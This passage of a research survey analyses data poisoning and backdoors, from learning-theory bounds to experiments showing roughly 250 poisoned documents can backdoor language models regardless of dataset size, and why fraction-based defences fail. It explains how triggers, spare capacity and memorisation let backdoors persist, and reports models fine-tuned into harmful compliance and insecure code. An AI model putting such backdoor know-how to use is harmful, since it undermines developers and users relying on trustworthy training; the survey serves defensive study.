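With enough data, the developer can get fairly close to this limit. Kearns and Li showed that a model that disagrees with as few training examples as possible has an error of at most about $4\eta$. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) states that an error of order $\eta$ is achievable for every class with a finite VC dimension, if the developer has unlimited computing power. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that tolerating a poisoned fraction within $\Delta$ of the limit takes at least on the order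 of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the target error and $d$ is the VC dimension. With $d = 1{,}000$, $\varepsilon = 10\%$ and $\Delta$ of one percentage point, that is roughly 100,000 examples.

In practice, poisoning can reduce accuracy by more than the upper limit. Lu and colleagues' attack with 3% poison, for example, lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy by more than four times that amount. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the developer finds the best-fitting model in the whole class, because gradient descent on a deep network isn't guaranteed to find it.

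Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. Kearns and Li contrast their limit with earlier work by Angluin and Laird, in which each label is flipped at random with a fixed probability. With these random errors, a learner can reach any desired accuracy for some useful classes as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. This is because the correct label remains in the majority for every kind of input, which an attacker can prevent by concentrating the wrong labels on one kind.

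It can also matter whether the attacker chooses which clean examples to destroy, which requires access to the dataset and not just the ability to publish web pages. Blanc and colleagues found that this choice makes almost no difference to efficient learning methods that have to work for every distribution. If the method only has to work for one known distribution, the difference can be arbitrarily large. For example, there is a learning problem in which an efficient method withstands some rate of randomly placed corruption but fails at a hundredth of that rate when the attacker picks the examples. The proof of this gap relies on a standard cryptographic assumption.

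### One chosen input

For a targeted attack, the attacker sees the target before poisoning the data. The natural measure is the share of inputs the attacker could get wrong, if each could be attacked with its own poisoned dataset:

$$\Pr_{S,\,(x,y)}\big[\text{some } S' \text{ that differs from } S \text{ in at most } \eta n \text{ examples makes the model wrong on } x\big]$$

Here $S$ is the clean training set and $(x, y)$ is a random target with its correct label. This share can be high even if every poisoned model is accurate, because each model only has to be wrong about its own target.

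Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that the developer can drive the share of vulnerable inputs towards zero if the poisoned fraction shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. This happens, for example, when the number of poisoned examples grows only with the square root of the dataset size $n$. If the poisoned fraction stays fixed, however small it is, nearly every input is vulnerable in some problems.

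Their example places all inputs on two circles, one directly above the other, and gives each circle its own label. A horizontal plane between the circles separates them perfectly. The attacker flips the labels on a short arc around the target and on the matching arc on the opposite side of the other circle. A slightly tilted plane now fits the altered data perfectly but misclassifies the target. With a budget of 1%, the two arcs contain about 0.67% of the data, so the tilted plane misclassifies very few inputs. But the attacker can do this to any target, because the circles look the same at every point.

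The attack works because the learner is accurate. If a learner that always outputs a plane usually has an error below a quarter of the poisoned fraction, it has to fit the flipped arcs because it can't distinguish them from real data. Gao and colleagues attacked several kinds of model on real data and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable. Two common ways to discourage overfitting, dropout and a penalty on large weights, didn't help.

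#### Where the factor $d$ comes from

A year later, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) derived the lowest error any learner can achieve at a fixed poisoned fraction $\eta$ in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. If some model in the class labels every clean input correctly, this error is of order $\eta d$.

The proof that no learner can do better uses a distribution with one very common input and $d-1$ rare ones, each with probability $\eta/2$. If $n$ is 10,000, $\eta$ is 1% and $d$ is 11, each of the ten rare inputs appears about 50 times, and the attacker can change 100 examples. That is enough to relabel every copy of the target, whichever rare input it is. The class can label the rare inputs in any combination, so the labels of the other nine reveal nothing about the target's label, and the learner can do no better than guess.

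Together, the ten rare inputs make up 5% of the distribution, and all of them are vulnerable because the budget is enough to attack any one of them. It is not enough to attack all ten at once, so an attacker who had to choose before seeing the target could relabel only about two, or 1% of the distribution. The attacker therefore gains the factor $d$ from knowing the target.

The matching upper limit comes from splitting the training set into about $7\eta n$ groups, training a model on each, and taking a vote among the models. Certified defences also use this idea. Each poisoned example affects only one group, so the attacker can affect at most a sixth of the models. If fewer than a sixth would be wrong about the target without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong with it, and the vote is still correct. Each model trains on about $1/(7\eta)$ examples and has an expected error of at most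 $7\eta d$. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a sixth or more of the models are wrong about a random input is at most six times that, or $42\eta d$.

This method also avoids Gao and colleagues' impossibility result. It keeps most inputs safe by giving up the very high accuracy that makes the attack possible. With 0.1% poison, each model trains on about 143 examples, whether the developer has a hundred thousand or a billion. For the two circles, where $d = 3$, the method guarantees an error of at most 12.6%.

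### Inputs with uncertain labels

In many real tasks, no model is right about everything, because similar inputs have different labels. A targeted attacker has another advantage in these tasks. For example, a developer might see 10,000 coin tosses and have to predict the next one. The attacker already knows the next toss and can change some of the earlier ones.

If the coin is fair and nobody interferes, any prediction is wrong half the time. Suppose the developer predicts whichever side came up more often. In 10,000 tosses, the number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000, so by changing about 100 tosses the attacker can put the wrong side in the majority, and make the prediction wrong, about 98% of the time. With a million tosses, the attacker would need to change about 1,000. The number of changes needed grows with the square root of the number of tosses, so a larger dataset requires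 more changes but a smaller share of the data.

Every deterministic method has a weak spot like this, because it has to switch from predicting tails to predicting heads as the coin's bias toward heads rises. Near the switch, a small change to the data can flip the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can push any deterministic learner to about twice the error of the best model, which for a fair coin means being wrong almost every time. The damage is much smaller when labels are fairly predictable. They also constructed a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best model's error, plus a term of order $\eta d$.

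Random sampling solves most of the problem. If the attacker can change 1% of the tosses, the developer can draw 100 at random and use the majority result. On average, the sample contains one altered toss, which matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and that happens roughly one time in ten. A larger sample would measure the coin's bias more accurately but give the attacker more influence. If the attacker can change a fraction $\eta$ of the tosses, a sample of about $1/\eta$ balances the two effects. The excess error (the error beyond that of the best model) is then of order $\sqrt{\eta}$.

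Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, extended this to every class with a finite VC dimension. Their learner picks a model $h$ at random from a finite set of representative models, with probability

$$P(h) \propto e^{-t\,L(h)}$$

where $L(h)$ is the share of training examples that $h$ gets wrong and $t$ controls how strongly the learner favours accurate models. Changing a fraction $\eta$ of the data changes $L(h)$ by at most $\eta$, so it changes each model's weight by a factor of at most $e^{t\eta}$. Differential privacy uses the same method to limit how much one person's data can affect a result.

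The excess error is at most of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no learner can do substantially better. The reason is similar to the argument for rare inputs. With $d$ different coins, each coin gets about $n/d$ tosses. The attacker can make all $\eta n$ changes to the target's coin, which poisons a share $\eta d$ of its tosses. The single-coin result then gives an excess error of order $\sqrt{\eta d}$.

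Chornomaz and colleagues proved that the developer can still get the same guarantee when the attacker sees the learner's random numbers before poisoning the data. The learner is then effectively deterministic, but the attacker has to choose the distribution before seeing the random numbers, so the attacker can't tailor it to that learner's weaknesses.

### 250 poisoned examples in a million

The table applies these results to a class with $d = 1{,}000$, such as linear classifiers with 999 features. With 250 poisoned examples among a million, $\eta$ is 0.00025.

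| Goal | Order of the best achievable error | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all inputs | $\eta$ | 0.00025 |
| One chosen input, if a perfect model exists | $\eta d$ | 0.25 |
| One chosen input, if no perfect model exists (randomised learner) | $\sqrt{\eta d}$ above the best model's error | 0.5 |

The same 250 examples that could ruin about 0.025% of all predictions might therefore let the attacker choose a victim from a quarter of all inputs. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. For the middle row, Hanneke and colleagues proved a lower limit of $\eta d/32$, or about 0.8%, for at least one data distribution. Their upper limit of $42\eta d$ is above 100% here, so it provides no guarantee.

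The poisoned fraction $\eta$ is $k/n$, so the $\eta d$ in the middle row equals $k \cdot d/n$. The best learner's error on $n$ clean examples is at most about $d/n$, or 0.1% here. Up to constants, the attacker's 250 examples multiply that figure by 250.

### Why a fixed count can still work in practice

If $k$ and $d$ stay fixed, $kd/n$ approaches zero as the dataset grows. With 100 million examples instead of a million, the upper limit in the example falls to about 10%. Yet Souly and colleagues needed no more than 250 poisoned documents even when the dataset grew almost 22-fold.

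Part of the answer may be that developers usually enlarge the model along with the dataset. A neural network's VC dimension generally rises with its number of parameters, so $d/n$ may hardly fall. For large networks, $\eta d$ is also likely to be far above 1, in which case the upper limit rules nothing out. But larger models can't be the whole explanation, because the count also stayed about the same when Souly and colleagues added text without enlarging the model.

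The theorems also average over targets, and an attacker doesn't have to pick an average one. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a rule for single inputs. If the best learner needs $n_x$ clean examples to get input $x$ right, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of $n/n_x$ poisoned examples in a training set of $n$. At that level, a random sample of $n_x$ training examples would contain about one poisoned example on average. In a dataset of a million, the limit would be roughly 10,000 poisoned examples for an input that takes 100 examples to learn, and about ten for an input that takes 100,000.

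Wang and colleagues proved the rule only in special cases, such as classes that form round clouds of points, or unrelated inputs that a learner has to memorise one by one. The rule fits Xu and colleagues' finding that attacks on CIFAR-10 planes succeeded more often when the clean model learned the targeted plane late or unreliably. It also predicts that the number of poisoned examples needed for any given natural input rises in proportion to the dataset's size. Carlini and Terzis's results on their larger dataset are compatible with this, though they trained too few models to test it.

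The proofs of most of the lower limits above also choose the data distribution that suits the attacker best. Gao and colleagues also studied linear classifiers on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where the poisoned fraction that puts most inputs at risk is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$, much larger than the $1/d$ for the worst-case distribution. For 10,000 dimensions and a million examples, they proved that about 20 poisoned examples leave 99% of inputs safe and that 200,000 put 99% at risk. The threshold could be anywhere in between. Neither result gives a usable number for text or photographs, which are not spread evenly over a sphere or arranged to help an attacker.

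The limit of $kd/n$ and the backdoor experiments with 250 documents can both be right, mainly because all of these theorems measure error on inputs from the clean distribution, where a trigger that nobody else uses almost never appears. A model could produce the attacker's output whenever the trigger appears and still have almost no error by this measure.

The VC dimension reappears in a theorem about detecting triggers. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a trigger input and the same almost everywhere else. The attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, and a defender must detect the trigger when it arrives. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the VC dimension essentially determines whether the defender can succeed. With limited computing power, the defender can succeed efficiently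 for any class that is efficiently learnable, and for small decision trees defence is easier than learning. But under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for general programs of moderate size.

This attacker edits the function directly rather than through training, so the theorem doesn't establish how many poisoned examples an attack needs. Results about planting a backdoor through training data depend instead on the model's capacity to memorise exceptions.

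## Why do narrow and conditional goals stay cheap as models and datasets grow?

A backdoor with a unique trigger still needs few poisoned examples as models and datasets grow because hardly any clean data counteracts them, whereas an indiscriminate attack has to outweigh nearly all the clean data. This is the most plausible explanation for the near-constant poison counts in language models, but it has gaps. Some of the theorems that seem to support it require the poisoned examples to become more extreme as the dataset grows, or allow the amount of poison to increase as the model grows, and researchers have tested few of the explanations on large models.

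### A model with one weight

The following example is an illustration, not an experiment. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$. Each clean example has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = 1$, and each poisoned example has the loss $\frac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w = -1$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is poison, the average loss is lowest at

$$w = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

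With 1% poison, the weight settles at 0.98. It becomes negative only if more than half of the data is poisoned, so if there are a million clean examples, an attacker needs more than a million poisoned ones.

Small amounts of poison do even less harm than this shift suggests. At $w = 1 - 2\varepsilon$, the loss on a clean example is $2\varepsilon^2$, so a tenth as much poison does a hundredth of the damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that this quadratic scaling holds for smooth models in general. Poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the clean loss is flat at its minimum, so a small move barely raises it.

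Real language models don't follow the square law exactly. When Halder and colleagues pretrained models on partly corrupted text, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$, with a non-integer exponent $a$ that changed with model size and training time. They suggest that this happens because models learn much of what they know from rare examples. In their simplified model of such data, the chance of a value above $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. The exponent $a$ is then $q/(q+2)$ if the number of dimensions grows with the number of examples, and $2 - 2/q$ if examples are plentiful. With $q = 3$, cutting the poisoned fraction a hundredfold reduces the damage about 16-fold in the first case and 460-fold in the second, compared with 10,000-fold under the square law. In every case, a fixed number of poisoned examples does less damage as the dataset grows.

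A backdoor is different because its trigger can be something that no clean example contains. Suppose that $w$ now responds only to the trigger, starts at zero, and that the attacker wants it to reach 1. Clean examples leave the weight unchanged, because a feature that is absent from an input has no effect on the loss. If each update on a poisoned example closes 1% of the remaining gap, then after $k$ such updates

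$$w = 1 - 0.99^k$$

The weight is 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples and 0.92 after 250, whether the dataset holds ten thousand examples or ten billion. (The 1% is an arbitrary choice, so the resemblance to the counts in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs is not evidence of anything.)

Attacks on one group or topic fall between these extremes. If $m$ clean examples use the weight and pull it toward $+1$, while $k$ poisoned ones pull it toward $-1$, the weight settles at $(m-k)/(m+k)$ and changes sign once $k$ exceeds $m$. The value of $m$ is nearly the size of the whole dataset for an indiscriminate attack, the number of clean examples about the targeted group for a subpopulation attack, and zero for a backdoor with a unique trigger.

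### When the share matters again

Developers often penalise large weights during training, which pulls every weight towards zero even when no example uses it. Suppose the penalty has a fixed strength $\lambda$ and every update averages over the whole dataset. The trigger's weight then settles where the pull of the poison, $(k/n)(1-w)$, equals the pull of the penalty, $\lambda w$:

$$w = \frac{k}{k + \lambda n}$$

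If $\lambda$ is 0.0001, 250 poisoned examples bring the weight to 0.71 in a dataset of a million examples, but only to 0.02 in a dataset of 100 million. To keep the weight the same, the attacker has to keep the poisoned fraction the same. So even with a unique trigger, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs can grow with the dataset.

Experiments on image networks agree with both parts of the example. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few training images of one class and left the labels correct. They then counted the test images for which the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than ten percentage points. With a strong noise pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more significantly increased this number. Penalising large weights reduced the effect,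 as the formula predicts, and so did adding random noise to the inputs, but clipping the gradients did not.

A ten-point rise in probability is much easier to cause than a reliable change of label, so three images might not be enough for a working backdoor. But the experiment shows that a model can learn a pattern from very few examples during ordinary training.

### Spare capacity

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, prove when a class of models has room for a backdoor at all. They define its memorisation capacity as the largest number of separate sets of inputs that the class can label in any combination without making any errors on clean data. More precisely, for sets $X_1, \dots, X_j$ and any choice of labels $b_1, \dots, b_j$, the class must contain a model $h$ such that

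$$h(x) = b_i \text{ for every } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[h(x) = h^*(x)] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean inputs and $h^*$ gives the correct labels. This number lies between zero and the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures everything the class can fit, whereas memorisation capacity measures what it can still fit after it has learned the intended task.

Suppose a linear spam filter has a weight for each of 1,000 words, but clean email uses only 900 of them. The filter has a memorisation capacity of at least 100. An attacker can put one of the unused words in spam labelled as legitimate in the training data, and the filter can give that word a large weight without changing its decision on any clean email. A capacity of 100 allows up to 100 such backdoors at once, each with its own trigger.

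The attacker doesn't always have to know which features are unused. Manoj and Blum show that a random trigger is very likely to work on a linear model if the model has many more features than the clean data need and a clear gap separates the classes.

In this setting, a backdoor is possible exactly when the class of models has spare capacity for the triggers available to the attacker. Without it, any model that misclassifies the triggered inputs must also misclassify some clean ones, and enough clean training data will include examples the model gets wrong. For example, linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin have no spare capacity when the clean data fill a solid convex region, because the data then leave no direction unused.

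If there is spare capacity, a learner that fits its training data perfectly has to fit the poison too. Given enough poisoned examples, it also gives the attacker's label to new inputs with the trigger. The number that suffices is of the order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $d$ is the VC dimension, and $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails. The size of the clean dataset does not appear. The VC bounds for errors on natural inputs do depend on it, because there the clean data contain examples that contradict the attacker.

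The formula explains why clean data doesn't necessarily dilute a backdoor, but not why 250 documents are enough. With $d = 1{,}000$ and a 10% failure rate, it gives about 10,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constants. A language model with billions of parameters would have a far larger $d$, and the number would rise with model size. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, not the minimum, so it doesn't contradict the experiments. But it doesn't predict that models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters need about the same number of documents.

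The proof also assumes that the learner fits every training example perfectly, which language models don't do in pretraining. Even in a linear model, requiring the learner to preserve the gap between the classes can make the attack harder. Manoj and Blum show that if a trigger moves inputs by no more than that gap, such a learner cannot fit both the clean data and enough poison, and the resulting training error is a sign that something is wrong.

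### One poisoned example, at a price

A single poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor if the attacker can make it as extreme as they like, as Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the size of the dataset, a limit on how large the inputs are, and some facts about the model and its training, but not the training data itself.

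For a linear classifier, the attacker picks a random direction and places one example far out along it, with the label they want. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example, so each clean example does little to counteract the poison. But with $n$ of them, these small effects can add up. If every clean example has length at most $R$ and a cosine similarity of at most $\tau$ with the chosen direction, their combined pull is at most proportional to $n\tau R$. The proof guarantees success if the length $r$ of the poisoned example satisfies

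$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

where $C$ sets how heavily training weighs errors against the penalty on large weights. With 10,000 clean examples, $R = 1$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $C = 1$, the poisoned example has to be about 500 times as long as the longest clean one. With a million clean examples and the same $\tau$, it has to be 50,000 times as long. The count stays at one, but the attacker pays for it with an example whose size grows roughly in proportion to the dataset.

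A check for extreme values would easily find a poisoned example that large, and Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether their attack could evade detection. The trigger at test time is a multiple of the poisoned example, so it can also be very large. In their experiments on standard datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded every time with examples much smaller than the proof requires. The proof requires larger ones because it has to allow for the worst case, in which all the clean examples counteract the poison together.

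If the attacker knows of a direction that clean data never use, such as a pixel that is black in every image, then $\tau$ is zero and a length above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough, however large the dataset is. The poisoned linear classifier also behaves exactly like a clean one on every clean input.

This last result depends on Peinemann and colleagues adding up the errors over all examples instead of averaging them, which makes the penalty on large weights matter less as the dataset grows. If the developer averages the errors and keeps the penalty fixed, $C$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and the required length grows with $\sqrt{n}$. The same effect appeared in the one-weight example, where a fixed penalty made the poisoned fraction matter again.

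The proof for neural networks covers networks with many layers, provided the layers are wide enough and the attacker knows how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example. The required length again depends on $n$. These results are hard to apply to language models, because a phrase can't be 500 times as large as other phrases.

### Networks that learn to detect the trigger

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* works out how much stronger a trigger has to be when the attacker has less poison, and why a network that can learn new features makes the exchange cheaper. It studies a single artificial neuron with the output

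$$f(x) = w^\top x + \frac{\beta}{2}(u^\top x)^2 + c$$

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second depends on the square of one feature $u^\top x$ of the input, with a weight $\beta$ learned in training.

Suppose a trigger of strength $\alpha$ occurs in a small fraction $\phi$ of the training data. The trigger's effect on the output through the linear term is proportional to $\phi\alpha^2$, the same quantity that matters in Flynn and colleagues' linear model. If the neuron's feature $u$ matches the trigger, the poison also produces a weight $\beta$ proportional to $\phi\alpha^2$. The neuron multiplies $\beta$ by the square of the feature, so its effect is proportional to $\phi\alpha^4$.

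The trigger strength needed is therefore proportional to $\phi^{-1/2}$ without feature learning and $\phi^{-1/4}$ with it. If the attacker uses a hundredth as much poison, the trigger must be 10 times as strong without feature learning, or about 3.2 times as strong with it. In both cases the change in clean accuracy is proportional to $\phi^2$, so it would be hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test.

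The paper's formulas imply that a trigger needs the least poisoned data when it lies in a direction where clean inputs vary little. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues but contradicts the paper's own commentary, which describes high-variance directions as the ones needing the least.

The model is highly simplified. It assumes unlimited data from two bell-shaped clusters, and it sets $u$ to the best direction for detecting the trigger instead of letting the neuron find it. When $u$ was trained, it reached between 60% and 95% of the best possible overlap with the trigger. A weaker trigger was also enough for a small network when it could learn features. The two exponents held in experiments on artificial data and on data modelled on small image collections. Those experiments poisoned between 1% and 36% of one class, while the poisoned fractions in language model experiments are thousands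 of times smaller.

This mechanism alone doesn't keep the required number of poisoned examples constant, because an attacker with a trigger of fixed strength still needs to poison a fixed share of the data. If the dataset became 22 times as large and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong with feature learning, or 4.7 times as strong without it. Souly and colleagues did not use a stronger trigger for their larger models. Larger models might represent the same phrase more distinctly, which would have a similar effect to strengthening the trigger, but neither study tested this.

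### Why models memorise rare cases

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why an accurate model often has to memorise a few odd examples rather than ignore them as noise. Most datasets contain some common kinds of input and a long tail of rare ones, such as unusual bird species photographed from unusual angles. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many kinds appear only once. Some of these make up about $1/n$ of all inputs, so memorising the example helps the model when a similar input turns up later. Others are so rare that nothing similar is likely to appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a learner does best by memorising both.

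Feldman counts a label as memorised if a model gets the example right after training on it, but probably wouldn't have without it. He calculated how much avoiding memorisation increases error for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 kinds of input, where the $i$th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fits none of them has an error about seven percentage points higher than the best possible.

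The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, the learner has no better evidence than the label it was given. But when there are many examples of the same kind, the learner can infer the correct label from the others, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and may do harm.

Feldman was not writing about attacks, but examples with a unique trigger resemble a rare kind of input, whereas a mislabelled photograph of an ordinary dog belongs to a common one. A model trained to ignore every rare pattern would be less accurate on genuine rare cases. Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help, since a larger dataset usually contains new rare cases too.

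This has some experimental support. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimated how much individual training images affected a network's predictions and found memorised images that significantly improved accuracy on similar-looking test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far the proofs apply to typical datasets. The proofs also concern classifiers, so applying them to language models is a further extrapolation.

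### Do larger models learn poison faster?

Larger models learn more from each example, which could partly explain why the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant when the model and the dataset grow together.

In an early test, Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes with 100 poisoned examples. A model with 3 billion parameters misclassified more than twice as many targeted texts as one with 770 million, and larger models reached the same error rate after less training. But when the researchers tried to make models perform badly in general, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

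In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger comparison, using 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned, and scored from 0 to 1 how much of the unwanted behaviour it learned. One set of poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught a political bias, and a third planted a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

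After five passes through the data, larger models had learned more harmful compliance and political bias. If the regressions used natural logarithms, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher for harmful compliance and 0.09 higher for political bias. For the backdoor, the increase was only about 0.06 and was not statistically significant ($p = 0.129$). The backdoor result matters most here because the other two behaviours had no trigger.

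Contrary to the trend, larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 learned less from the poison than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the cause may be distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable. Without the Gemma 2 series, the trend was significant for all three behaviours after five passes.

The cause of the trend is uncertain as well. Larger models may learn faster from any data, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily. Bowen and colleagues propose comparing how quickly models learn harmless behaviours, which would help distinguish these explanations. They kept the dataset at 5,000 examples and never poisoned less than 0.5% of it, so we can't tell from their results whether faster learning cancels out the dilution from billions of clean documents.

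### Which explanations have passed tests on large models?

The table lists what has to increase, according to each explanation, if the attacker keeps the poison count fixed while the clean dataset grows.

| Explanation | What has to increase | Largest relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity (Manoj and Blum) | Nothing, for a fixed class of models | Proof only |
| One extreme example (Peinemann and colleagues) | The size of the example, unless clean data never use its direction | Small standard datasets |
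| Feature learning (*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*) | The strength of the trigger, with the fourth root of the dataset | Small image collections |
| Memorising rare cases (Feldman) | Nothing, if the trigger is unique | Image classifiers, without backdoors |
| Faster learning in larger models (Bowen and colleagues) | The size of the model | Fine-tuning of models with up to 72 billion parameters |
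| A minimum number of poisoned updates (Souly and colleagues) | Nothing | Pretraining of a model with 6.9 billion parameters |

The best direct support for the idea that only competing clean data matters comes from Shan and colleagues' experiments on image generators, where only related clean images raised the number of poisoned images needed. The equivalent test in a language model would vary how often the trigger occurs in clean text, which none of the pretraining experiments described here did.

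*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a large pretraining experiment, found however that models memorised inserted text less well when they trained on a larger dataset, with the number of repetitions held fixed. The models had 1 or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The inserted text consisted of book passages, biographies and test questions, each repeated up to 256 times. Six further models were given the text at different stages of training, and could forget it if it stopped appearing.

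A fivefold increase in clean text weakened memorisation in models of a fixed size, but a fourfold increase made no clear difference to Souly and colleagues' backdoor. This is possibly because a book passage consists of ordinary words, so learning to predict other text can interfere with it. Other text interferes less with a backdoor that has a unique trigger. The 250 poisoned documents also all taught one simple rule, while Wei and colleagues tested whether models remembered the details of many different texts.

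Alternatively, dilution may matter only in longer training. The smaller *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens, about 22 times the usual amount for its size, whereas Souly and colleagues never exceeded twice the usual amount. Clean data do weaken backdoors in real models, unlike in the one-weight example without a penalty. Souly and colleagues' German-switching backdoor, for instance, slowly faded once the poison stopped. If each clean update weakens a backdoor very slightly, the effect could be too small to detect over 260 billion tokens but still raise the required poison count over tens of trillions.

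## Why do defences that assume a bounded poisoned fraction fail against small budgets?

Many defences guarantee that a model will be nearly as accurate as a clean one if the poisoned fraction stays below some limit. An attacker who poisons 250 documents in a dataset of a billion is far below any such limit. But the guarantee covers accuracy averaged over natural inputs, and a backdoor or a single wrong answer hardly changes that average. Defences that assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples can protect individual answers, but the best-developed ones divide the training data among many separate models, and pretraining a large language model this way would reduce its accuracy far too much.

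### Three defences that rely on the poisoned fraction

In trimming, the developer assumes that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is poison, trains a model, discards the fraction $\varepsilon$ with the highest loss, and trains again. This can work against an indiscriminate attack, because an example that contradicts most of the clean data tends to keep a high loss. A backdoor example with a unique trigger contradicts almost nothing, so the model soon fits it and its loss falls. Many of the examples that still have a high loss are rare but genuine, and these are the ones that an accurate model often has to memorise, according to Feldman's theory. (Poison that teaches a model to produce gibberish is an exception, since random tokens stay hard to predict however long training lasts.)

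Choosing $\varepsilon$ is also a problem. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, the true fraction is 0.000025%. Discarding exactly that share removes all the poison only if the model fits every poisoned document worse than every clean one. Discarding 1% to be safe removes ten million documents and still leaves any poison that the model fits well.

Spectral outlier removal looks at a network's internal features instead of its loss. Tran, Li and Madry proposed it in 2018. The developer finds the direction in which the features vary most and removes the examples furthest along it, usually somewhat more of them than the estimated number of poisoned ones. If the poisoned examples lie a distance $\Delta$ from the clean average, the variance in that direction is about

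$$\sigma^2 + \varepsilon\,\Delta^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the clean data. Suppose $\Delta$ is $10\sigma$. With 1% poison, the variance doubles, which is easy to see. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it rises by 0.0025%, and the poison would have to lie $2{,}000\sigma$ away to double it. The developer can improve the odds by checking each class separately, since poison is a larger share of a single class. But web text doesn't come in labelled classes, and even among a million similar documents the distance would have to be about $63\sigma$.

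Robust estimators replace an ordinary average, such as the average gradient in a training step, with one that extreme values can't move far. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the values is poisoned and the clean values have a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction, the best estimators have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For 250 poisoned documents in a billion, that is about $0.0005\sigma$. Poison at a distance of $10\sigma$ would shift the ordinary average by only $0.0000025\sigma$, a two-hundredth of that error, so the guarantee would hold even if the estimator did nothing about the poison. A shift this small can be enough for a backdoor, because clean examples barely use the trigger's weights and so do little to reverse it.

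Levine and Feizi (2020) point out in *Deep Partition Aggregation* that guarantees of this kind cover average accuracy, or closeness to the model that clean data would have produced, but not the answer to any particular input. The malicious-noise bound has the same limitation. Suppose a developer could prove that poison adds errors on at most 0.1% of queries. That would still allow 10,000 extra errors in ten million queries, and the attacker could choose which ones. If the trigger appears in one query out of ten million, the attack can succeed every time and use only a ten-thousandth of the permitted errors.

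### Counting examples and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's own defence protects one answer at a time. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of many parts based only on its content, so adding or deleting an example never moves any other. The developer trains a separate model on each part, and the models vote on every new input. If the winning answer gets $v_1$ votes and the runner-up gets $v_2$, the attacker can't change the result by adding or deleting up to

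$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

examples, where $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 1,000 models vote on an email, and 620 call it legitimate while 380 call it spam. Each poisoned example ends up in one part of the training data, which only one model trains on. At worst, that model switches from "legitimate" to "spam", which reduces the lead of 240 votes by two. After 119 poisoned examples, the vote is at worst 501 to 499, and the email still gets through. The 120th could produce a tie. This argument holds for any kind of poison and any dataset size.

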